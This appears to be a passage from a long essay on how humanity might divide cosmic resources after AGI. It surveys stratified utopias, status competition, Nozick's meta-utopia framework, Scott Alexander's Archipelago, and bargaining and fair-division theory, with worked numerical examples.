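| Both kinds of values have comparable influence | 50% | One value system, or AIs with alien goals, may dominate |
| Everyday values still want only near resources | 45% | Reflection, status or selection may make them expand |
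| The division lasts | 30% | Contracts may fail, or attack may prove easier than defence |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 5%, though the author calls this calculation naive. The true figure would be higher if the premises tended to be true together. That seems likely for the last two, since people who still want only the region around Earth have no reason to break the agreement.

The author also worries that aliens might leave humanity with too few galaxies to satisfy everyday values. A model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues suggests that humanity would meet other expanding civilisations within 200 million to 2 billion years, and would hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. But even 100,000 galaxies would be plenty for people who want ordinary comfortable lives, so most of the loss would fall on people with more expansive values.

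One reader objected that *Stratified Utopia* starts with an appealing future and works backwards to arguments for it. The author agreed and put the chance at 5–10%. The reader also pointed out that some ideals are horrible to other people. If one person thinks wild nature is full of suffering and another thinks living in an AI-managed environment is torture, they can't both be content with the same Earth. The author answered that people who hate the suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, and so would care far more about distant galaxies. But the author had no good answer for someone who simply wants no suffering on Earth.

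The reader also thought that the plan would throw away more than 90% of the universe's value, depending on how much of the universe became matter devoted to a single ideal. This objection reflects a conflict that the onion doesn't settle. Letting people with everyday values keep Earth takes almost nothing from anyone else, but those with expansive values all want the same distant galaxies, and each group may regard the others' use of them as waste.

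### Status competition

Some people want more than others have, however much everyone has. If a party cares only about its share of the total, growth does not reduce the conflict, because the party prefers 90% to 50% just as strongly whatever the size of the total. Drexler grants that the desire for status limits his argument, and he finds the desire for power over others more troubling. He hopes that large gaps in wealth can coexist with high living standards for everyone.

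The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term positional goods in 1976. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes Hirsch to have meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as old master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. Economic growth doesn't produce more of them. If many people apply for three attractive jobs, the three with the best qualifications get them. If everyone studies for longer, there are still only three jobs, and the extra study is largely wasted. In a settled cosmos, the most important positional good might be Earth, since settling more galaxies wouldn't produce a second Jerusalem.

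*Stratified Utopia* argues that rivalry for status is unlikely to spread to the stars, because people today show off with expensive possessions rather than heavy ones, and a home on Earth would cost far more than a remote star system. But that would leave the rivals competing for Earth, the one place that everyday values need. The paper also argues that competing for status uses up resources without changing anyone's rank, which gives the competitors a reason to agree to stop. They do have that reason, but Tyssedal shows that Hirsch saw the same waste in competition for jobs and housing, where individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

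Status could also make people want distant resources directly. Forethought imagines someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has.

### Whether reflection makes people hungrier

*Stratified Utopia* offers an introspective test in which a person imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger. It claims that the part of them that enjoys parties would not be thrilled. It also cautions that the test may not be fully reliable, because people think about the universe in the abstract and might behave differently if they could actually claim a galaxy.

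Everyday values might expand in several ways. A person might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI would then pursue distant resources that its owner had never wanted. Someone who came to think in terms of fundamental physics, which has no special "here" or "now", might stop caring so much about Earth. People who spent a lot of time with AIs might come to care about minds in simulations, which could exist anywhere. On the other hand, a believer will not accept a replica of a sacred site, and parents who want to protect their families may refuse any reflection that would weaken that wish. Values might also become locked in before they had time to change.

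Forethought thinks it plausible that people who reflect with the help of superintelligent advisers will be much more likely to adopt values that are proportional to resources. They could do so without giving up all their other values. A woman who still wants her family and her weekend parties, but has also come to believe that every additional happy life is good, would have a use for every galaxy. The arithmetic of mixed values above suggests that even a weak belief of this kind could have this effect.

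The timing of a settlement would then matter a great deal. Forethought points out that people who bargained today might get most of what they want from goods they can have enough of. Once they were very rich, they would care mainly about wants that keep growing, which are much harder to satisfy for everyone at once. An early agreement would therefore be easier to reach, but the same people might later regret it and try to get out of it.

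### Whether competition selects for hunger

Values can also spread without anyone changing their mind. Hanson argues that competition will eventually favour those who plan over very long periods, because they will outlast and outgrow those who don't. Forethought describes how this could happen peacefully. Patient people save and invest more, and altruists may choose to have more children, so over many generations people with their values could come to control most of the wealth. This takes time, so it would have little effect if people divided the cosmos soon and the division held.

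Being patient is also different from wanting vast resources. Someone who wants a village or a shrine to survive for a trillion years is as patient as any utilitarian, but may need no more than one planet. *Stratified Utopia* rejects a division by time, in which everyday values would have everything for a million years before expansive values took over, because the handover would evict distant descendants from their homes.

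The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a harsher kind of competition in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He starts with the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that people with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use. A utilitarian and a machine that wants only paperclips would then gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually made with them. A group with modest wants could likewise gather extra resources to protect itself.

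Carlsmith thinks the assumption could fail against what he calls locust-like values, which aim only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would fall behind. Other competitors could agree to slow down, since the waste hurts them all, but locusts have no reason to agree because they want to burn resources.

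Nobody has found such a value system, and nobody knows whether the physics of space travel would make burning a galaxy worthwhile. The danger would be smaller if settled star systems were easy to defend, since a modest group could then keep its home while faster-growing groups went around it. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defenders would have the advantage in space, and their confidence surprises him.

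## The case for many communities under one framework

Groups that could keep their homes safe would be free to live by their own ideals. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought this was the best kind of utopia people could hope for, and he called it a meta-utopia. The first two parts of his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defend a minimal state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Nozick expected readers to find such a state uninspiring, so in the third part he argues that it would be a framework in which any group could try to build its ideal community, as long as nobody had to join or stay.

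### Worlds that anyone can leave

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which someone imagines a world to live in and fills it with people. Those people can do the same, so anyone who dislikes the first world can leave for one of their own. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world that they would prefer.

If a man makes himself absolute monarch of a world, his subjects will leave, because they would all be better off in the same world without him. Worlds also have to compete for members. If a doctor would be worth 100 units to the people of one world and they offer her 60, another world that values her equally can offer 70. Nozick concludes that people would end up receiving about as much as their presence is worth to others, as workers do when many firms compete to hire them.

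Nozick lists four ways in which real life falls short of his model. Nobody can create ideal neighbours at will, communities interfere with each other, moving and learning about other places take time and money, and some communities will try to hide the alternatives from their members. He concedes that coming close to an ideal can be worse than something quite different, so he offers separate arguments for a real-world framework.

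### Why one community would not suit everyone

Nozick's first argument is that people differ too much for one community to suit everyone. He lists three dozen people, including Moses, Picasso, the anarchist Emma Goldman and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for them all. Even if each person has one objectively best life, those lives may be too different for any single community. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a summary of Nozick's chapter, gives the example of the Amish, who choose to live without electricity, while most of their neighbours think their own lives are better with it.

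People with the same values can also weigh them differently. Someone who would give up some safety for adventure needs a different community from someone who would not.

Nozick adds that even if one kind of society were best for everyone, nobody could discover it just by thinking. He asks readers to picture cavemen designing the best possible society for all time. He prefers what he calls a filter, in which many groups try out their ideas, people leave the communities that disappoint them, and others copy the ones that flourish. The whole world would adopt one way of life only if everybody chose it.

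How well the filter works depends on why people stay. A community that lasts is probably a good one if people stay because they like it, but its survival is weak evidence that it is good if they stay because they can't afford to leave or have never heard of anywhere else.

Communities inside the framework don't have to be libertarian. A kibbutz can share all its income and refuse to exempt a member who objects, although Nozick thinks a nation may not do this to its citizens. He gives two reasons for the difference: people in a small community meet face to face, so they can't avoid conduct that offends them, and they may own their land jointly. A group that settled a whole galaxy, though, would be far larger than any nation, and most of its members would never meet. Nozick's reasoning suggests that they should be able to opt out of its rules without moving away, unless joint ownership of the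 galaxy is enough to justify refusing them.

### A government for the archipelago

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander worked out what such a framework might have to do. He starts from the liberal rule that people may do as they like if they harm nobody. If only violence and theft count as harm, nobody can ban a billboard that leads more people to smoke, but if indirect harms also count, every group can demand a ban on whatever it thinks corrupts society.

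Alexander proposes letting groups live apart. He imagines a wizard who discovers a chain of empty islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives, social justice activists and free marketeers each set up communities with their own charters. People who want to lose weight can set up one where nobody leaves open boxes of doughnuts at work.

The wizard then sets up a central authority called UniGov, whose army stops communities from invading one another. UniGov also acts against pollution that crosses borders and against broadcasts to communities that don't want them. Anyone who wants to leave their community can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and if the community tries to stop them, UniGov burns its city. Alexander thinks the right to leave would also help those who stay, since factory owners would treat workers better if workers could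 easily leave.

Robin Hanson offers a way to sort these tasks in a 2020 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He calls life inside a utopia its garden, its dealings with outsiders its wall, and the larger system around it the world. He imagines a human quarter in a city of aliens. It is too small to supply itself, so its residents must work and trade with beings they can't fully understand or trust.

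Hanson thinks little can be said in general about gardens, the inner life of communities, because a good one depends on the people in it. He has more to say about walls, the rules for dealing with outsiders. Simple rules that apply to any stranger would save a community from inventing new ones for each kind, so very different utopias might want similar walls. One such rule is to pay outside experts only for results, which works even if the buyer can't judge their methods. In these terms, UniGov runs the world outside the gardens and part of every wall, and it interferes inside gardens mainly to protect children.

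### A stage on the way

Nozick wanted the framework to be permanent. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), instead proposes a halfway stage, called viatopia, from which society would be well placed to reach a near-best future even though nobody can yet describe one. He compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life and wants to keep options open.

MacAskill distrusts plans for a perfect society because later generations have often found them appalling. He also thinks solving the most urgent problems one by one won't be enough, since superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once. People would need some way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. He would aim for things that help with almost any goal, such as abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war.

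Many communities could flourish in a viatopia, but perhaps only for a time. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts viatopia with liberal pluralism. Liberal pluralists want to protect the right to leave, possibly for ever, because they think it is wrong for anyone to dominate others. Supporters of viatopia want to keep options open because nobody yet knows which future is best, so the two groups could disagree if people ever became confident of the answer.

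MacAskill also wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which rules out some options to protect the rest. Nozick openly accepts the same trade-off. He would make the framework permanently voluntary, but let individuals sign away their own freedom, even by selling themselves into slavery. If everybody did so, the framework would stop working until their children grew up.

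### Children

Nobody chooses the community they are born into. Nozick says that children must somehow learn what else the world offers, but admits that their parents might not want them to know about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. Alexander would overrule such parents by having UniGov set strict rules on child-rearing and send a teacher to every community. The teacher would explain how to leave and describe the other communities, always starting with the capital, which admits anyone.

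These lessons would help a teenager who already felt out of place more than one who had grown up believing that leaving was a betrayal, and Alexander says he has no perfect solution. Technology could make the problem worse. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, suggests that states might one day manufacture citizens who share the state's values and so never want to leave.

Nozick faced the same problem in his thought experiment, where a man could imagine slaves who wanted above all to live in his world. His solution was to forbid people to create others in ways they know will produce that desire. A real framework might need a similar law, but it would be hard to write because most parents try to shape what their children want.

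### What leaving costs

Suppose a woman's life in her community is worth *v* to her, the best alternative is worth *w*, and the move itself would make her worse off by *c*. She leaves only if *w* − *c* is greater than *v*. Her community can therefore be worse for her than the alternative by any amount up to *c* without losing her. In Nozick's thought experiment *c* is zero, which is why the monarch ends up alone.

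A free ticket removes only one obstacle to moving. Alexander points out that Americans can easily move to another state with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons. Their homes, jobs, friends and families keep them where they are. He doesn't think the Archipelago is a practical plan for today's world, which also lacks empty land. He has more hope for online communities, where people can choose whose rules to live under without moving.

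Nozick recognised that leaving is harder than declining to join, especially for someone who has spent decades in a place before its rules change. He suggested that people joining a community sign a contract that entitles them to compensation if the community departs from an agreed structure. They could use the money to move. But people born there would have had no chance to negotiate such a contract.

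People who leave may also have obligations to those who stay. A community might have trained a doctor who agreed to work there, or a man might be abandoning his family. UniGov would charge extra taxes to people who used a high-tax community's schools and then moved away to avoid paying for them. Such charges may be fair, but they raise *c*. Distance would also raise *c*. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that travellers to another star might find their destination unfamiliar by the time they arrived.

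### Communities that outgrow the others

A community could come to dominate the rest without using force. If it started with 1% of the population and grew by 1% a year through births while the others stayed the same size, it would be as large as all the others combined after about 460 years.

Alexander's free ships would help a fast-growing community, because its surplus members could keep claiming new islands. If every community had a fixed territory instead, rapid growth would leave a community with less land per member. But once all the land was taken, later dissenters would have nowhere to found their own community.

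Persuasion can have a similar effect. A community that lost 1% of its members to its neighbours every year and gained nobody would shrink to 37% of its original size in a century. Nozick would accept this if the members who left had chosen freely.

Nozick also saw that size alone might attract people. If a community of *n* people produces *n*² units of benefit and shares them equally, each member gets *n* units. The largest community is then the best one to join, even for people who care little for its way of life. According to the survey, liberal pluralists can accept that everyone ends up with the same values by free choice, but not through competitive pressure that leaves them no real alternative. In his example, people choose freely but under that kind of pressure.

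AI might make the distinction harder still. Ramsahoye worries about propaganda tailored to each person's psychological weaknesses, and about gradual manipulation that feels voluntary.

### Open borders and stable cultures

A community that feared being absorbed could close its borders. Ramsahoye uses two variables to show why this is dangerous. Cultural integrity is how well communities pass their way of life on to newcomers and children. Membrane permeability is how easily people and ideas cross community borders. Combining high and low values of the two variables gives four outcomes.

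| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **High cultural integrity** | Enclosure: communities keep their ways of life, but nobody can leave | Meta-utopia: distinct communities last, and people move between them |
| **Low cultural integrity** | Collapse: communities lose their identities, and no outside influence revives them | Takeover: one culture spreads until the others disappear |

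Cultural integrity here refers to the civilisation as a whole, since a culture that conquered all the others would be very stable. Ramsahoye places the present world somewhere between the four outcomes. Even if every closed community were a good place to live, he would still object that people could not move between them and that nothing would narrow the communities down to the most morally advanced.

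Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the paper, calls the conflict between the two variables the symmetry problem. Border controls and information filters can keep out an invading culture, but they also trap members, suppress dissent and shut out ideas that might correct the community's mistakes. Removing these barriers lets the invading culture in. Aggarwal thinks a safe middle course depends on whether communities can defend themselves selectively, and that nobody yet knows whether they can.

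Under Alexander's rules, communities decide whom to admit, while UniGov makes sure that anyone can leave. This works only if somewhere will take the people who leave, so the capital has to be open to everyone. Similar rules are harder to make for ideas. A child can't choose between communities without hearing about them, but a parent who fears outside influence may see lessons about other communities as the start of an invasion.

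### What the framework must enforce

Nozick limits the central authority to settling disputes, protecting the right to leave and stopping communities from seizing one another's people or property. His views had changed little by 2001, when he wrote that a society should coercively demand only what he called the ethics of respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes this ethics as a set of negative rights, meaning rights against interference. These limits would rule out the taxes that Forethought favours to fund moral public goods.

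Alexander's UniGov does much more, with its school lessons, limits on broadcasting and taxes on people who leave. Ramsahoye wants a democratic world federation that could intervene nonviolently in communities that trap their members. If defences against aggressive persuasion proved too weak, he would exclude expansionist cultures from the system or even eliminate them. Enforcing such rules across many star systems would also require policing enormous distances.

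People could leave any community but not the authority that protects their right to leave. Liberals already accept this arrangement with the state. After AGI, though, the authority might have to restrain groups or machines far more powerful than anything a state controls today, and whoever could do that could also abuse the power.

Nozick says that almost every utopian could accept his framework. He distinguishes people who only want their ideal community to exist, people who hope to persuade everyone to join it, and people who would force everyone into it. The first group can support the framework wholeheartedly, and the second can accept it. The third will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them.

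However, some people in the second group would have reason to object to Alexander's version. Missionaries couldn't broadcast to communities that had chosen not to listen. Parents would have to allow lessons about other ways of life even if they believed the lessons would damn their children. When an individual's freedom to choose conflicts with a community's wish to preserve itself, the framework puts the individual first. That is a moral view, so the framework has its own value system, though one that leaves more room for other value systems than most do. Alexander seems comfortable with this, since he imagines that the islanders would be proud of the Archipelago as well as of their own communities.

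People who reject that moral view might still accept the framework as a bargain. Ramsahoye thinks even expansionist cultures could agree to it to avoid a war and secure a region of their own. But a culture that agreed on these grounds would have reason to break the agreement if it later expected to win a war.

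## Shares set by bargaining power

Realists think a settlement will last only if it gives each side at least what it could expect from a war, so stronger groups get larger shares. Tomasik bases the shares on each side's chance of winning an all-or-nothing contest, which depends on its money, political support, technology and potential for growth. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated division, roughly in line with their odds of winning, to a war.

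Tomasik admits that this conflicts with common ideas of fairness and democracy, which give everyone an equal say. He sums up his position as "might makes right" and sees no way around it. In one of his examples, a farmer believes that Black Americans should be slaves. A compromise between this farmer and the opponents of slavery would be more than 99% against slavery, because the opponents have almost all the power. The example is reassuring only because the stronger side is also right. In places where slaveholders once held almost all the power, the same kind of compromise would have left slavery almost intact.

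### A fight at nine to one

Suppose two factions want the same resources, and each values a share *s* of them at √*s*. The stronger faction has a 90% chance of winning a war, and the winner takes everything. The disagreement point is the expected value of fighting for each faction, which is 0.9 for the stronger and 0.1 for the weaker.

The weaker faction prefers a deal if √*s* is more than 0.1, which means any share above 1%. The stronger faction keeps 1 − *s*, so it prefers a deal if √(1 − *s*) is more than 0.9, which means giving up less than 19%. Both factions would therefore rather settle on any share for the weaker faction between 1% and 19% than fight. The range is wide because both dislike risk. The stronger faction, for example, is as happy with a certain 81% as with a 90% chance of everything.

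The realist argument doesn't settle where in this range they will agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He listed conditions that an agreement between two rational people of equal skill should meet:

- No other agreement is better for both of them.
- If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Changing the units of one person's scores makes no difference.
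- If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would choose it again from any shorter list that includes it.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. The parties should choose the agreement that maximises:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two sides' scores under the agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their scores at the disagreement point. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points by his own scoring and Jack gains 5 by his. The product of their gains is 60, the highest that any swap of their belongings gives.

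The best split gives the weaker faction the share *s* that maximises (√*s* − 0.1) × (√(1 − *s*) − 0.9), which is about 8.4%. The weaker faction's score rises from 0.10 to 0.29, and the stronger faction's from 0.90 to 0.96.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that they objected to Nash's condition about shorter lists. They replaced it with the requirement that new opportunities should never hurt a party if they leave the other side's best possible result unchanged. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain:

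(*u*₁ − *d*₁) ÷ (*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) ÷ (*m*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the scores each side gets from the best deal the other would accept. The weaker faction's best deal gives it a 19% share, and the stronger faction's gives it 99%. Each gets about 58% of its greatest possible gain when the weaker faction's share is 8.7%, so the two rules nearly agree in this case.

People may not follow either rule. Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining formula can be understood as a forecast of what negotiators will do or as an arbitrator's advice. Realists need a formula that works as a forecast, but laboratory experiments have not consistently supported any of them. Some participants simply look for an easy division that benefits both sides.

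### Better odds and stronger nerves

The next table shows what happens as the odds change, with both factions still valuing a share at its square root.

| Weaker side's chance of winning | Least it accepts | Most the stronger side concedes | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 9% | 51% | 28.4% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 1% | 19% | 8.4% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2% | 0.7% |

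The weaker side's share stays a little below its chance of winning, which fits Fearon's claim. But a group can also have bargaining power that doesn't come from its odds in a war. Tomasik imagines that his staple machine, which has a third of the power, can fit paperclips inside its staples. It can offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources, and both it and the paperclip machine would benefit.

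Attitudes to risk affect the shares as much as moderate changes in the odds do. In the next table, the weaker side always has a 10% chance of winning. A side that values a share in proportion to its size is indifferent to risk.

| Weaker side values a share at | Stronger side values a share at | Shares both prefer to war | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its square root | Its square root | 1% to 19% | 8.4% |
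| Its square root | Its size | 1% to 10% | 4.8% |
| Its size | Its square root | 10% to 19% | 14.5% |
| Its size | Its size | None | 10% (same as war) |

Resource-hungry groups therefore get better terms than cautious ones with the same odds. Kıbrıs reports more generally that, under either rule, a party does better when its opponent is more averse to risk. This gives every party a reason to seem less averse to risk than it is. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate the tariff the country will charge on European goods. The country gets a third of the maximum tariff if it admits to disliking risk, and half if it pretends to be indifferent to it. A faction's true values may be just as hard for its rivals to check as the country's attitude to risk.

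### Whether power also divides the gains

Under Nash's solution, power affects the disagreement point, but the parties divide the gains beyond it as equals. In *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, Esteban and Sákovics (2008) think this is inconsistent. They follow Thomas Hobbes, who held that what people could get without a social contract limits the terms they will accept in one.

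They imagine two siblings who disagree over an inheritance of ten euros. A court case would waste seven euros on lawyers and leave the stronger sibling with two and the weaker with one. Nash's solution would guarantee them those amounts and split the other seven equally, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5. But the siblings could agree to the court amounts first and go to court only over the remaining seven. The stronger sibling would again get twice as much as the weaker, so the stronger could insist on at least four in total and the weaker on at least two. Repeating the argument leads to a split of 6.67 and 3.33, the same two-to-one ratio as in court.

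This reasoning leaves the weaker faction much worse off in the nine-to-one example. After the factions agree that the weaker side's 1% and the stronger side's 81% are safe, they could fight over the other 18%. The weaker side would value that smaller war as much as a guaranteed 1.8% of the total, and the stronger side as much as a guaranteed 97.1%. These become the new minimum shares, and repeating the reasoning brings the weaker faction to about 1.9%, less than a quarter of what Nash's solution gives it.

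The difference depends on whether the factions could fight a limited war. Esteban and Sákovics point out that countries at war sometimes agree to spare civilian targets or avoid certain weapons. But a faction that won a war over 18% of the cosmos might go on to take more.

Having more than two factions would further complicate the bargaining, because some could ally against the others. Tomasik notes that game theorists have proposed at least three ways to extend the theory to several parties, and that these methods can give different answers.

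### What happens without a deal

The figures so far assume that the factions would fight and that the winner would take everything undamaged. If the war destroyed half of the resources, the weaker faction's expected score would fall from 0.10 to 0.07 and the stronger faction's from 0.90 to 0.64. Nash's solution would then give the weaker faction 24%, because the destruction would lower the stronger faction's score by more.

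Without a deal, the factions might also live apart, each settling whatever stars it reached. If that would leave them with 20% and 80% of the stars, neither would accept less than its share in a deal. The weaker faction would get more than twice as much as it does when the alternative is an undamaging war. Or the status quo might continue, as in Kıbrıs's example, where the country keeps its current tariff and stays out of the European Union if the talks fail.

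The right disagreement point depends on why the parties want to settle. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two parties who take turns making offers. In one model they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down for good. As these pressures become very small, both models approach Nash's solution, but the disagreement point is what the parties have while the talks continue in the first model and what they would get after a breakdown in the second. A war that nobody would really start should therefore have little effect on the terms.

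Some theorists use more than one fallback. Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, let the division depend on both the status quo and the outcome the parties threaten. They found a class of solutions instead of one simple formula.

### Making the alternative worse

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other without the other's consent. He extended the theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In this version, each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, knowing that the choice will affect the bargain.

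In the nine-to-one example, the weaker faction could rig half of the resources to blow up if it lost the war. Its expected score from fighting would stay at 0.1, but the stronger faction's would fall to 0.64, and Nash's solution would raise the weaker faction's share from 8.4% to 25%. The stronger faction could also threaten to do things the weaker faction abhors after a victory. If this lowered the weaker faction's expected score from fighting to zero, and the weaker faction had rigged nothing, its share would drop from 8.4% to 6.5%.

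Either side can therefore gain by making a failure to agree worse, even though this creates nothing that anyone wants and causes real harm if a threat is carried out. Forethought adds that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat were carried out.

A threat works only if the other side believes it, and a party whose threat has failed may not want to carry it out, since doing so would hurt that party too. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give Nash's theory of threats a firmer foundation by developing a suggestion he made but never pursued. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two parties deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. Factions that share a galaxy for a very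 long time would be in that position.

### When to settle

Tomasik compares a small but growing movement to a startup whose founders are deciding whether to sell. The movement to reduce wild animal suffering is weak today, but he thinks it could grow a great deal, so he would not accept a poor compromise now. But waiting is risky. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued the company at less than that.

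If everyone can foresee the growth, the movement doesn't need to wait, because its chance of eventually winning already reflects that growth. A movement that is tiny today but has a 30% chance of winning in the end should get about 28% now under Nash's solution. Waiting makes more sense if the other side underestimates the movement. Suppose its opponents put its chance at 10%. They would concede at most 19%, and the movement would do better to hold out if it were sure that a few more years of growth would change their minds. Tomasik thinks people can sometimes foresee such shifts, because moral opinion, unlike the stock market, often moves in a predictable direction.

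Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for settling early. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner could take nearly everything. Each country now has 10 units of resources. The winner would have 10,000 and the loser 1. If both value resources logarithmically, each would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each 5,000. Both would prefer the equal split as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning.

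As events reveal who is ahead, the leader has less to gain from sharing, and once it is certain to win it has no reason to share. In the nine-to-one example, suppose the factions will learn in a year whether the weaker side's chance of winning is 20% or zero, with each equally likely. If they wait until then to agree on shares, the weaker side will get either 18% or nothing, which lowers its expected score from 0.29 to 0.21. The stronger side's expected score also falls slightly, from 0.957 to 0.953.

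This argument assumes that people already know what they want. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a companion post to Forethought's essay, warns that early deals would let people commit themselves to enormous consequences before they were wise enough to do so. They might also be unable to recover from a bad deal, since they could no longer earn back their wealth by working.

### A galaxy and a garden

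Very unequal parties also need some way to compare what they want. In *Gains from trade* (2013), Stuart Armstrong imagines a negotiation between the New Republic, which rules a galaxy, and a slug that may own one leaf. One simple method scores each party's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1, and chooses the outcome with the highest total. Under this method, the slug's wish for more leaves would count as much as the wishes of everyone in the Republic, so a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production would go to the slug.

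Armstrong proposes a different scale, on which each party scores 0 for what it has without a deal and 1 for what it would have if it controlled all of the other's decisions. The Republic could gain only a leaf by controlling the slug, so one leaf is worth a full point to the Republic. The slug would need a galaxy's worth of leaves to gain one point. Adding the two scores therefore favours the Republic almost completely.

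A commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that the rule can give one person everything. Suppose two people both value resources in proportion to their amount, and one owns slightly more. The richer one has slightly less to gain from controlling the other, so each unit counts for slightly more in the richer person's hands, and the rule gives that person everything. Armstrong agreed, and explained that any rule that maximises a total will tend to pick such extremes. He defended his rule by arguing that people who don't know whom they will meet would gain from it on average.

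Nash's solution doesn't need a common scale, because doubling all of one side's scores leaves the result unchanged. Kıbrıs shows this with a version of the tariff negotiation in which neither side minds risk. When the European Union's scores double, Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both leave the tariff at half the maximum. A rule that gives both sides equal gains raises it to two-thirds, although nobody's preferences have changed.

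Nash's solution can give people with small wants everything they want, even if they have little power. Suppose one group wants only a garden, another values resources in proportion to their amount, and the gardeners have a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a war between them. The gardeners still get their garden for certain, as long as it takes up less than about one part in two billion of the total, which is far more than a whole star system. But if they had no chance of winning and nothing to trade, the other group would gain nothing from a deal with them, and Nash's solution would not protect their garden.

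## Shares set by fairness and agreed in advance

Defenders of fair shares think it is unjust to leave powerless gardeners with nothing, because a group may win through luck, an early start or better computers, none of which makes its ideals more worthy. They would divide cosmic resources by a rule that doesn't depend on who would win. They must also explain what makes a division fair and why a group that expects to win would accept it.

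### Cutting and choosing

Mathematicians who study fair division often use two standards. A division among *n* parties is proportional if each party thinks its own share is worth at least 1/*n* of the whole. It is envy-free if no party would rather have another's share. Each party judges by its own values, so neither standard requires comparing one party's satisfaction with another's.

If the parties divide everything and value a share at the sum of its parts, an envy-free division is always proportional, because a party with less than 1/*n* must think that someone else has more. A proportional division may still not be envy-free. One of three groups might value its own share at a third of the whole and the others' at a half and a sixth. Its share is proportional, but it envies the group with the half.

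Two parties can avoid envy if one divides the resources into two piles and the other chooses. Suppose villagers score the resources near Earth at 80 and the distant ones at 20, while expansionists score them the other way round. If the villagers divide and know nothing about the expansionists, they should make two piles that they score at 50 each. One could hold 62.5% of the near resources and the other everything else. The expansionists score these piles at 12.5 and 87.5 and take the second.

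If the villagers know the expansionists' scores, they can do much better. They can offer a pile with slightly more than 62.5% of the distant resources, which the expansionists score just above 50, and keep the rest, which they themselves score at almost 87.5. The two sides could also trade near resources for distant ones and score 80 each. All three divisions are envy-free, so envy-freeness doesn't settle which one to choose. It also doesn't help people with nosy preferences, meaning preferences about what others do with their own lives or shares.

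### Caesar's offer

Sometimes the parties must agree on a single policy and have nothing to divide. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) uses the example of Julius Caesar and Marcus Bibulus, the feuding consuls of 59 BC. Each possible policy is a point between 0 and 1. Caesar wants the lowest point and Bibulus the highest.

A consul's score for a policy is the fraction of all possible policies that he thinks are no better. A policy at 0.3 scores 0.7 for Caesar and 0.3 for Bibulus. The compromise is the policy that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible, which here is the policy at 0.5. The scores depend only on how each consul ranks the policies, so neither gains by exaggerating how strongly he feels.

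To reach the compromise, Caesar first proposes a set of policies. Bibulus can pick one of them, or he can reject the set and propose one of his own that is at least as large, from which Caesar must pick. If Caesar offers everything from 0 to 0.3, Bibulus can get 0.3 by accepting, but he does better by rejecting the offer and proposing an equally small set, from 0.7 to 1, from which Caesar will pick 0.7. Caesar's best opening offer is everything from 0 to 0.5, because Bibulus can then get 0.5 either way.

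Echenique and Núñez prove that two players who think ahead will always reach a compromise of this kind, under fairly mild conditions. An arbitrator can run the procedure without knowing what either side wants.

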